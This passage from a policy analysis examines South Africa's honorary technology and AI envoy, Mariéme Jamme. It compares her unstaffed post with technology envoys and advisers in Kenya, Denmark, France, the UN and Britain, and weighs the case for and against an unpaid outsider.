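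An envoy who attends these meetings can change which problems get discussed and what words the co-chairs use. She can also meet funders and learn from countries that have already tried a rule. She can't move a supercomputer or oblige an American company to open its models to African inspectors. South Africa's mines, which produce about 70% of the world's platinum and 38% of its manganese, give it more leverage, but an envoy without executive power cannot use them to bargain.

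Jamme could still do some damage by seeming to choose a side on South Africa's behalf. Malatsi describes the country's stance as neutral and has said it would consider an invitation to Pax Silica on its merits. An American official told Reuters that countries that want to join both groups "can't have it both ways". If Jamme praised one of the groups too warmly on stage, she might appear to have abandoned that neutrality.

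An envoy who claims to bring South Africans' views into these meetings also needs to know those views. The Global Center on AI Governance and the country's Human Sciences Research Council used a representative survey of 3,095 people and found that around two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited understanding of what "AI" means. Most South Africans may therefore not yet have an opinion on AI governance for her to pass on. Jamme could report what people say about job applications, school and the price of data, and work out herself what this implies for AI.

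### Who has spoken for South Africa since July 2026

| Date | Event | South Africa's representative | Jamme as envoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue, Geneva | Not established; no minister on the UN's featured list | Not on the featured list |
| 17–20 July | World AI Conference and WAICO launch, Shanghai | Blade Nzimande, science minister | No record found |
| September | UN General Assembly, New York | Speaker on AI not established | No record found |
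| November | AI opportunity conference, San Jose | President Ramaphosa | No record found |
| 17 November | Africa Tech Festival, Cape Town | Deputy President Mashatile, by video; Mondli Gungubele, deputy communications minister | No record found |

The UN's list of featured guests in Geneva included a minister or prime minister from four of South Africa's six neighbours (Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho and Namibia), as well as Kenya's technology envoy. The South Africans listed were all there in other roles, such as Marivate for the scientific panel and Phumzile Mlambo-Ngcuka, chancellor of the University of Johannesburg. But the list is a selection of prominent guests, including company executives and campaigners, and doesn't cover whole delegations. South African diplomats and Jamme could easily have attended without being listed.

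The record is clearer for Shanghai. SAnews' *South Africa, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* (2026) reports that Nzimande, the science minister, met his Chinese counterpart and promised to help get WAICO running. They discussed AI, joint laboratories, quantum computing and youth development. Nzimande was doing the kind of technology diplomacy that is in Jamme's job description.

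Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework* that South Africa also used the General Assembly to seek a commitment to a global AI framework. *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, announced a day of talks in New York that same month, on 21 September, about science, policy and capacity. The event would have suited an envoy well, but there is no evidence on whether Jamme attended.

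In November the President himself made the case for South Africa to investors at the *South African AI opportunity conference* in San Jose. Mashatile (2026) opened the *29th Africa Tech Festival* in Cape Town by video and noted Malatsi's absence.

A copy of Mariéme Jamme's website from 30 July 2026 does not mention the envoy post, but the site also describes the 2015 summit that adopted the Sustainable Development Goals as still to come, so she evidently doesn't use it for news. In late July, the World Economic Forum still listed her as founder and chief executive of iamtheCODE. The archived copy of the charity's news list ends in February 2026, five months before the announcement.

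None of this proves that she has been inactive. Envoys do much of their work in private, and little of it may reach the public. For example, the organisers of the closed-door meeting in India published the topics but did not include who said what in their annual report. She may also have appeared on a panel that only social media covered, or advised Chikunga by telephone. Geneva is a particularly weak test because the press reported her appointment on the day the Dialogue opened, and her government would have had to register speakers earlier.

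The San Jose event is a somewhat better test because it took place four months after the announcement and was about partnerships with technology companies, which are part of her brief. The government had good reason to mention her if she attended, but a clash of dates or an unbudgeted flight could explain her absence if she didn't. The women's department could settle these questions by publishing a list of the events she has attended as envoy.

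### Dates ahead

Jamme will have several chances to take a public part over the next year.

- **December 2026.** Nzimande's department holds Science Forum South Africa, to which he has invited China's science ministry. It is in South Africa, so an envoy with no known travel budget could meet foreign officials cheaply.
- **Mid-February 2027.** Ramaphosa wants practical AI initiatives within 90 days of his Silicon Valley trip, as van Rooyen (2026), in *Ramaphosa's AI investment pitch in Silicon Valley*, reported on 17 November. If one of them involves training or access for women, young people or disabled people, Jamme would be an obvious person to help find partners.
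- **May 2027.** The second Global Dialogue meets in New York, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The scientific panel's next report will inform it. In 2026 applications to help chair a session closed 39 days before the opening. If the UN keeps the same interval, South Africa would have to put Jamme forward in late March or in April.
- **2027, month not announced.** South Africa hosts a special World Economic Forum summit, which the foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, announced at Davos in January.

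The New York session may be the last Dialogue, because the General Assembly has not yet authorised another. The scientific panel has a three-year term, but participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised were unsure what would follow the session. An envoy who hopes to get women and disabled people mentioned in the co-chairs' summary should therefore not count on a third attempt. She would need to start months before the session, by asking African governments and the Group of 77 to include the same point in their statements.

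The World Economic Forum summit suits Jamme's experience better than the others. It attracts the kinds of companies and foundations she already works with, and as host, South Africa can press for sessions on subjects it cares about. She could propose one on AI and disability, with South African users of the technology as speakers, and ask each company attending to commit to something specific, such as testing its hiring software with blind applicants by a fixed date.

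## How technology envoys have worked elsewhere

Technology envoys have achieved most when they had officials to help them and one specific thing to negotiate or organise. Kenya's envoy has an office and works for the President. Denmark's technology ambassador, the French and UN envoys and a British AI adviser also had government or UN staff. South Africa has announced nothing similar for Jamme. Ministers, career diplomats or other countries share the credit for much of what admirers say these people achieved.

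### Kenya's envoy and his office

Kenya's president, William Ruto, appointed Philip Thigo, who also chairs Jamme's charity, as Special Envoy on Technology in March 2024. Kwame Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance, gives the most favourable account of Thigo's work in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*. He writes that Kenya was the first African country to create such a post. The envoy's office belongs to both the presidency and the foreign ministry. CIO Africa's *Of Kenya's First Special Envoy On Technology* lists three tasks: advising the presidency, supporting the technology industry and bringing people together around Kenya's digital plans.

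President Ruto was listening to Thigo before Thigo became envoy. Nairobi News' *Rachel Ruto's employee speaks after landing top UN Artificial Intelligence position* described him as an adviser to Ruto when he joined the UN's advisory body on AI in October 2023, five months before he became envoy. Opoku counts that seat among the successes of Kenya's approach, but the envoy post cannot have produced it. A government that created the same post but appointed someone its president didn't already listen to might get much less from it.

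Thigo also has a working office, though its headcount and budget are unknown. The Office of the Special Envoy on Technology's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) describes an unusually busy month. The office ran a session for senior cabinet officials on using AI in executive decisions, including the risk to confidential papers. Thigo spoke to military leaders about autonomous systems and discussed access to AI chips with Denmark's technology ambassador. Kenyan attachés about to go abroad received training on AI and social media.

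The Action Lab and the Emerging Technologies Institute met to turn Kenya's AI strategy into projects. They cut a list of 40 possible uses of AI to 17, judging each by its public value, readiness and potential to grow. They also agreed to close stalled projects and record what went wrong. An envoy without staff would struggle to do this routine administrative work.

The newsletter also covers ride-sharing, satellite images, digital payments and Gulfood360, a food trade fair due in Nairobi in May 2027. The office's mandate is about as wide as Jamme's, so it can claim a share of almost any success, and an outsider can hardly tell whether it has neglected something.

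### What Kenya has gained

The clearest result is a resolution on AI and the environment. The UN Environment Assembly, where UN members set environmental priorities, adopted it in Nairobi in December 2025. Kenya proposed it, and Armenia and the European Union co-sponsored it. Opoku calls it the first UN resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. The resolution instructs the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to report on AI's benefits, risks and impacts, including energy and water use, electronic waste and demand for minerals.

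Negotiations weakened the text somewhat. According to Citizen Digital's *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly*, Kenya's draft focused on sustainability throughout an AI system's life, from mining the raw materials to disposing of the hardware. The Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* says the EU had hoped for a more ambitious text but valued the clear mandate that the adopted version gave UNEP. A report is a modest result, but governments can use it later to argue for standards.

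In the Kenyan press, *Kenya takes global lead as Amb. Philip Thigo champions Africa's role* (Orwongo, 2025) put Thigo "at the forefront of this diplomatic success". He probably played an important part in choosing and promoting the subject. But *Kenya gets 3 resolutions adopted as UN Environment Assembly closes in Nairobi* (Nation, 2025) quotes the environment minister, Deborah Barasa, on the outcome. Kenya's other two resolutions were on sport and drug-resistant infections, so its diplomats could evidently get a text adopted on subjects far from Thigo's. Kenya and Peru withdrew a fourth draft, on environmental crime, after very little progress.

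Kenya also joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, as the only African country among its ten founding members. The network brings together governments that study how to test advanced AI, and it held its first meeting in San Francisco. President Ruto again deserves part of the credit. He had made a state visit to Washington six months earlier, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *A New Chapter in U.S.-Kenya Relations Links Silicon Valley and Silicon Savannah* (2024) describes the technology ties that came with it.

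Membership lets Kenya take part in the network, but testing models also requires researchers and computers. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) summarises a February 2026 panel on AI safety in Africa that included Thigo. The panel, held more than a year after Kenya joined the network, listed AI safety institutes among the things Africa still needed to build.

Three more of Thigo's projects are unfinished:

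- In July 2026 he met Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in Silicon Valley. Lusige (2026), in *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*, reports that they discussed health, education, training for public servants and research on African priorities. He does not report a signed agreement or any money.
- In September 2026 Thigo announced that Kenya was working on an AI safety declaration with other countries, including Australia and the United Kingdom. According to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026), the subject had gained momentum from a session between Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, which covered the safety of children.
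- Kenya will be the first African host of the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, as Nyambura reports in *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa*.

Some of the praise for Thigo is too generous. Nyambura (2024), in *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list*, credits him with a key role in the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI and with leading the creation of Kenya's national AI strategy. The Assembly adopted that resolution in March 2024, the month of his appointment. The United States led its drafting, and Kenya was one of several original co-sponsors. Kenya's information and communications ministry launched the AI strategy a year later, after a consultation that began in April 2024. Thigo may have contributed to both, but neither is good evidence of what an envoy's office can do.

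Kenya's reputation in technology is also much older than its envoy post. The mobile money service M-Pesa started in 2007 and has 34 million customers in Kenya. Opoku treats M-Pesa as an earlier example of the same approach, but it could equally explain why foreign companies are willing to talk to a Kenyan envoy.

Thigo has the open support of Kenya's foreign minister, an advantage South Africa could easily copy. In July 2025 the minister, Musalia Mudavadi, launched the envoy's TechPlomacy Connective, a forum for officials, companies and civil society. Daniele's *Kenya launches TechPlomacy connective to champion inclusive digital future* quotes Mudavadi as saying that a 2025 government policy paper put technology diplomacy "at the core of our international engagement". A foreign diplomat who heard this would know that Thigo had the foreign ministry's backing.

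### What critics in Kenya say

No prominent Kenyan criticism of Thigo's own post is known, but in August 2026 critics attacked William Kabogo, the minister for information and communications, for his lack of technical qualifications. He answered in Citizen Digital's *'My Job is not to write code or program computers'* (2026) that his job was to coordinate resources, a defence Jamme could also offer.

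The more serious criticism concerns the people around President Ruto generally. In 2025 the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, challenged the creation of 21 offices for presidential advisers. Thigo's was not one of them. On 22 January 2026 Justice Bahati Mwamuye declared the offices unconstitutional. His judgment, the High Court of Kenya's *Katiba Institute v Attorney General & 2 others* (2026), found several failings:

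- The President's office named the people it wanted before anyone had established a need for the posts.
- The Public Service Commission, which is supposed to assess such requests independently, often approved them within days.
- The requests did not contain the required analysis of workload and cost, or compare the advisers' skills with those of existing officials.
- The government did not advertise the posts or consult the public, and it kept their number, functions and cost secret until the case forced some disclosure.

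The judge also gave the commission 90 days to audit every office created in the President's executive office since the 2010 constitution, especially those created since August 2022. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, places Thigo's post in that executive office, so the audit would probably have covered it.

The High Court refused in February to suspend its judgment (Capital Business, *Court upholds ruling scrapping presidential advisor offices*, 2026). On 13 March, the Court of Appeal suspended the judgment until it could hear the full appeal (Capital FM, *Court of Appeal Allows President Ruto's Advisers to Remain in Office*, 2026). No final decision or completed audit has been found.

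David Ndii, the best known of the 21 advisers, thought the judgment would change little. He called it a "pyrrhic victory" and said the advisers could carry on informally as a "kitchen cabinet" (Tongola, 2026, *Ndii rubbishes court ruling declaring presidential advisors illegal*). He is right that a president can ask anybody for advice, but informality suits an envoy much less than a private adviser, because an envoy's work is public and foreign governments need to know whom she represents.

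Kenyan law does not apply in South Africa, but the objections would still be worth answering there. An unpaid post avoids only one of them, the cost to the public wage bill. A government can just as easily handpick an unpaid envoy, have them duplicate a diplomat's work and keep the terms secret.

### Denmark's technology ambassador

Denmark took a more conventional route in 2017, when its foreign ministry made Casper Klynge, a career diplomat, its ambassador to the technology industry. He is generally regarded as the first such ambassador in the world. He had a base in Silicon Valley and colleagues in Copenhagen and Beijing. He was a salaried official who reported through the foreign ministry, not directly to the prime minister, and he could call on Danish embassies for help.

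The idea was that a handful of companies now affect Danish citizens as much as many foreign states do, so Denmark should deal with them through diplomats. The companies did not always agree, and Klynge said openly that it was hard to get meetings with the most senior people at the largest ones. In 2020 he left to work for Microsoft, which shows that a publicly paid envoy can still raise concerns about conflicts of interest.

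Tech for Democracy, which Denmark launched in 2021 under Klynge's successor, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, can be traced to the post. It asked governments, companies and campaign groups to make commitments on technology and human rights. Jeppe Kofod, then foreign minister, led it politically, and participants were responsible for carrying out their own commitments.

Denmark published its strategy for technology diplomacy only in 2021, more than three years after Klynge started. Kenya's AI strategy came a year after its envoy was appointed. South Africa is therefore not unusual in appointing an envoy before it has a strategy. Unlike Jamme, the Danish and Kenyan envoys worked inside the institutions that make foreign policy, where they could follow their governments' thinking from day to day.

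### France's summit envoy

Anne Bouverot is a closer match for Jamme in that she came from outside the diplomatic service. She had run the GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, and had co-chaired a national commission on AI that reported in March 2024. President Macron then made her his special envoy for the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Bouverot's job was to deliver one event, with a set date, place and guest list. She had to settle the programme with other governments, companies and researchers, and she had French officials to help her. France already had an ambassador for digital affairs, Henri Verdier, who handled ongoing diplomacy. Because Bouverot's role was limited to the event, the two posts could coexist without much confusion about who did what.

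About 60 countries supported the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, with initial commitments of $400 million. Bouverot and her team deserve credit for organising this, but the leaders came at Macron's invitation, India co-chaired the summit, and governments and foundations supplied the money.

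France, UNEP and the UN's telecommunications agency launched a coalition for sustainable AI at the French envoy's summit. Five months later in Nairobi, Mudavadi said the Kenyan government was establishing such a coalition with the same two agencies. Kenya is a founding member, according to the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Adoption of a first multilateral resolution on AI and the environment*, and Kenya's resolution at the Environment Assembly also addressed sustainable AI. The summit and the Kenyan envoy's resolution are probably best seen as two steps in a shared effort.

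### The UN's envoy

Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat, became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology in 2022. He is an under-secretary-general, one of the UN's most senior ranks, and heads an office with its own staff. The office became permanent in 2025 as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

Gill's record has the longest traceable chain of results. In 2023 António Guterres set up the advisory body on AI that Thigo joined, and Gill's office supported it. The body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, which governments adopted in the Global Digital Compact and have since set up. Gill had no vote at any stage. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the compact, and the member states could have dropped either proposal.

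Gill was in Cape Town in September 2025 when the United States rejected a G20 ministerial declaration on the digital economy. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency, had to issue a chair's declaration instead, as Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* recounts. At an event in the city, Gill advised African researchers to share data, pool resources and agree on common ways to evaluate projects. This was useful advice from a well-connected official, but it could not make up for the lack of US support, and an envoy from a single country would have even less influence over the US position.

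### Britain's AI adviser

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, is the closest of the five to a pure outsider. In 2024 the British government asked him to write a plan for using AI in the economy and public services. He delivered 50 recommendations in about six months, and in January 2025 the government accepted nearly all of them. Prime Minister Keir Starmer then appointed Clifford as his adviser on AI opportunities.

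Clifford could work quickly because officials in the technology ministry supported him and the Prime Minister wanted a plan. Critics worried about his investments in AI companies. He left in the summer of 2025, after about half a year as adviser, and Jade Leung of the government's AI Security Institute succeeded him. The plan continued after he left because departments had already taken responsibility for carrying it out.

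### How the posts compare

| Post | Appointer | Status | Staff and budget | Access to the leader | Policy to speak for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, technology envoy | President | Presidential envoy with the title of ambassador | Own office; size and budget unknown | Direct | Foreign policy paper and AI strategy, both 2025 |
| Denmark, technology ambassador | Foreign ministry | Salaried diplomat | Team in three cities at first; budget not established | Through the foreign minister | Technology diplomacy strategy since 2021 |
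| France, summit envoy | President | Outsider appointed for one event; pay not established | Government team; budget not established | Direct | National AI commission's report, 2024 |
| UN, technology envoy | Secretary-General | Under-secretary-general | Permanent office; budget not established | Direct, to the Secretary-General | Global Digital Compact, 2024 |
| Britain, AI adviser | Prime Minister | Outside adviser; pay not established | Help from ministry officials; budget not established | Direct | His own plan, which the government adopted |
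| South Africa, technology and AI envoy | Unknown; the women's department announced it | Honorary and non-executive | Unknown | Unknown | No national AI policy |

### Which features matter?

There is still little research on technology diplomacy, and much of it is by people who practise it. Klynge and two members of his team described the Danish experiment in *The Hague Journal of Diplomacy* in 2020. They stressed its global mandate and its presence in three time zones, which let the office deal with American and Chinese companies where they were based. They were assessing their own project after less than three years.

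Work on special envoys in general is more useful for understanding their authority. In a 2014 report for the United States Institute of Peace, the former American ambassadors Princeton Lyman and Robert Beecroft drew on the experience of envoys sent to deal with conflicts. They argued that an envoy needs a clear mandate, visible backing from top leaders, enough staff and good relations with the regular diplomats. These are practitioners' judgements about wars and peace talks, so they may not fully apply to AI, but foreign officials in both settings probably want to know whether an envoy can speak for her government.

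Opoku attributes Kenya's success to coordination. He recommends that other African countries create a dedicated post, seek seats on international bodies, host meetings and align their national policies with the African Union's. The list is plausible, but he derived it from a single country that he admires. To test it, he would also need to examine countries that took the same steps without success, and countries like Zambia, which helped lead the Global Digital Compact talks through its regular diplomats.

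The five posts above also don't show whether direct access to a leader or staff support matters more, because four of them had both. Denmark's post had staff but no direct access to the prime minister, and it still produced an international initiative, which is slight evidence that staff matter more. A settled national policy seems the least essential at the start, since Denmark and Kenya both managed for a while without a dedicated strategy. Nobody appears to have compared many countries with and without technology envoys, so these conclusions rest on a few cases that people wrote about because they were prominent.

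### The case for an unpaid outsider

An outsider can start quickly. Clifford wrote his plan in about six months, while South Africa's officials have been working on an AI policy since 2020. A government that waits for a law, a budget and recruitment may miss the negotiations it wanted to influence.

Jamme also brings contacts from running iamtheCODE that would take a diplomat years to build. Bouverot already knew the telecoms industry, and Thigo had directed the Africa programme of an American business school, the Thunderbird School of Global Management, according to ECOSOC's *H.E. Mr. Philip Thigo* (2025). Jamme can invite a company and a disability group to a meeting without committing anyone, whereas a minister's invitation can look like the start of official talks.

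Outsiders can also be blunter, saying things in public that career diplomats might well agree with but would find harder to say. At the February 2026 panel, Thigo told African governments to "stop competing" over data centres and admitted that "sometimes I stop being an ambassador". He warned that many governments think "AI is ChatGPT" and lack the skills to negotiate with companies worth trillions of dollars. He proposed shared negotiating tools and guidelines for buying AI.

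An honorary envoy also has the advantage of drawing no salary. In Kenya, Justice Mwamuye objected to the government adding highly paid advisers without abolishing other posts to offset the expense. If Jamme brings in even one good training programme, South Africa will have got very good value for money.

### The case against

The savings are smaller than they look because meetings require preparation and follow-up. If an envoy holds ten useful meetings a month and each needs two days of this work, that takes 20 working days, or roughly one full-time official. These numbers are invented, but Thigo's newsletter suggests that ten meetings would be a quiet month. If the government does not supply that official, the envoy's charity does the work or nobody does, and companies that get no reply will be less interested a few months later.

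The successful outsiders, Clifford and Bouverot, both had officials, a defined product and a leader who was waiting for it. Their success is good evidence for bringing in an outsider to do a particular job, but little evidence for giving one an open-ended worldwide mandate with no known staff.

Accountability is also weaker without a salary. A ministry can discipline an employee or move her to another job, but its main sanction against an unpaid envoy is to withdraw the title, which would embarrass the minister who gave it. Publishing more about an envoy's work would help. There is no record for Jamme comparable to Thigo's newsletter, which is full of praise for him but names many of the companies and officials his office met. A journalist or a member of parliament can use those names to ask what came of a meeting.

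Thigo gave a keynote at a forum held by the Chinese technology company Huawei in Barcelona in March 2026, where TelecomTV interviewed him for *Kenya's tech envoy outlines AI strategy for developing nations*. Company events are a normal part of this job, but an envoy without a travel budget also has less choice about which ones to attend.

The easiest objection to answer is that the envoy's work would overlap with that of diplomats. Kenya tied its envoy's office to the foreign ministry, Denmark put the post entirely within its own foreign ministry, and France gave its envoy responsibility for one event. Any of these arrangements would work for South Africa. It could, for example, ask Jamme to organise the technology sessions of the World Economic Forum summit it will host in 2027 and leave work on UN texts to DIRCO.

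Staff and official status do not guarantee that a post will last. In 2022 the US State Department opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy under an ambassador-at-large, Nathaniel Fick, who reported to the deputy secretary of state. He left when the administration changed in January 2025, and a reorganisation that year placed the bureau lower in the department and moved some of its cybersecurity work elsewhere. The remaining officials could still keep its files and contacts. The UN's technology office also kept running after its first envoy went on leave within days of starting in January 2021, with an acting head in charge until Gill arrived the following year. An envoy who works alone, however, takes her contacts with her when she leaves, unless the department has kept a record of them.
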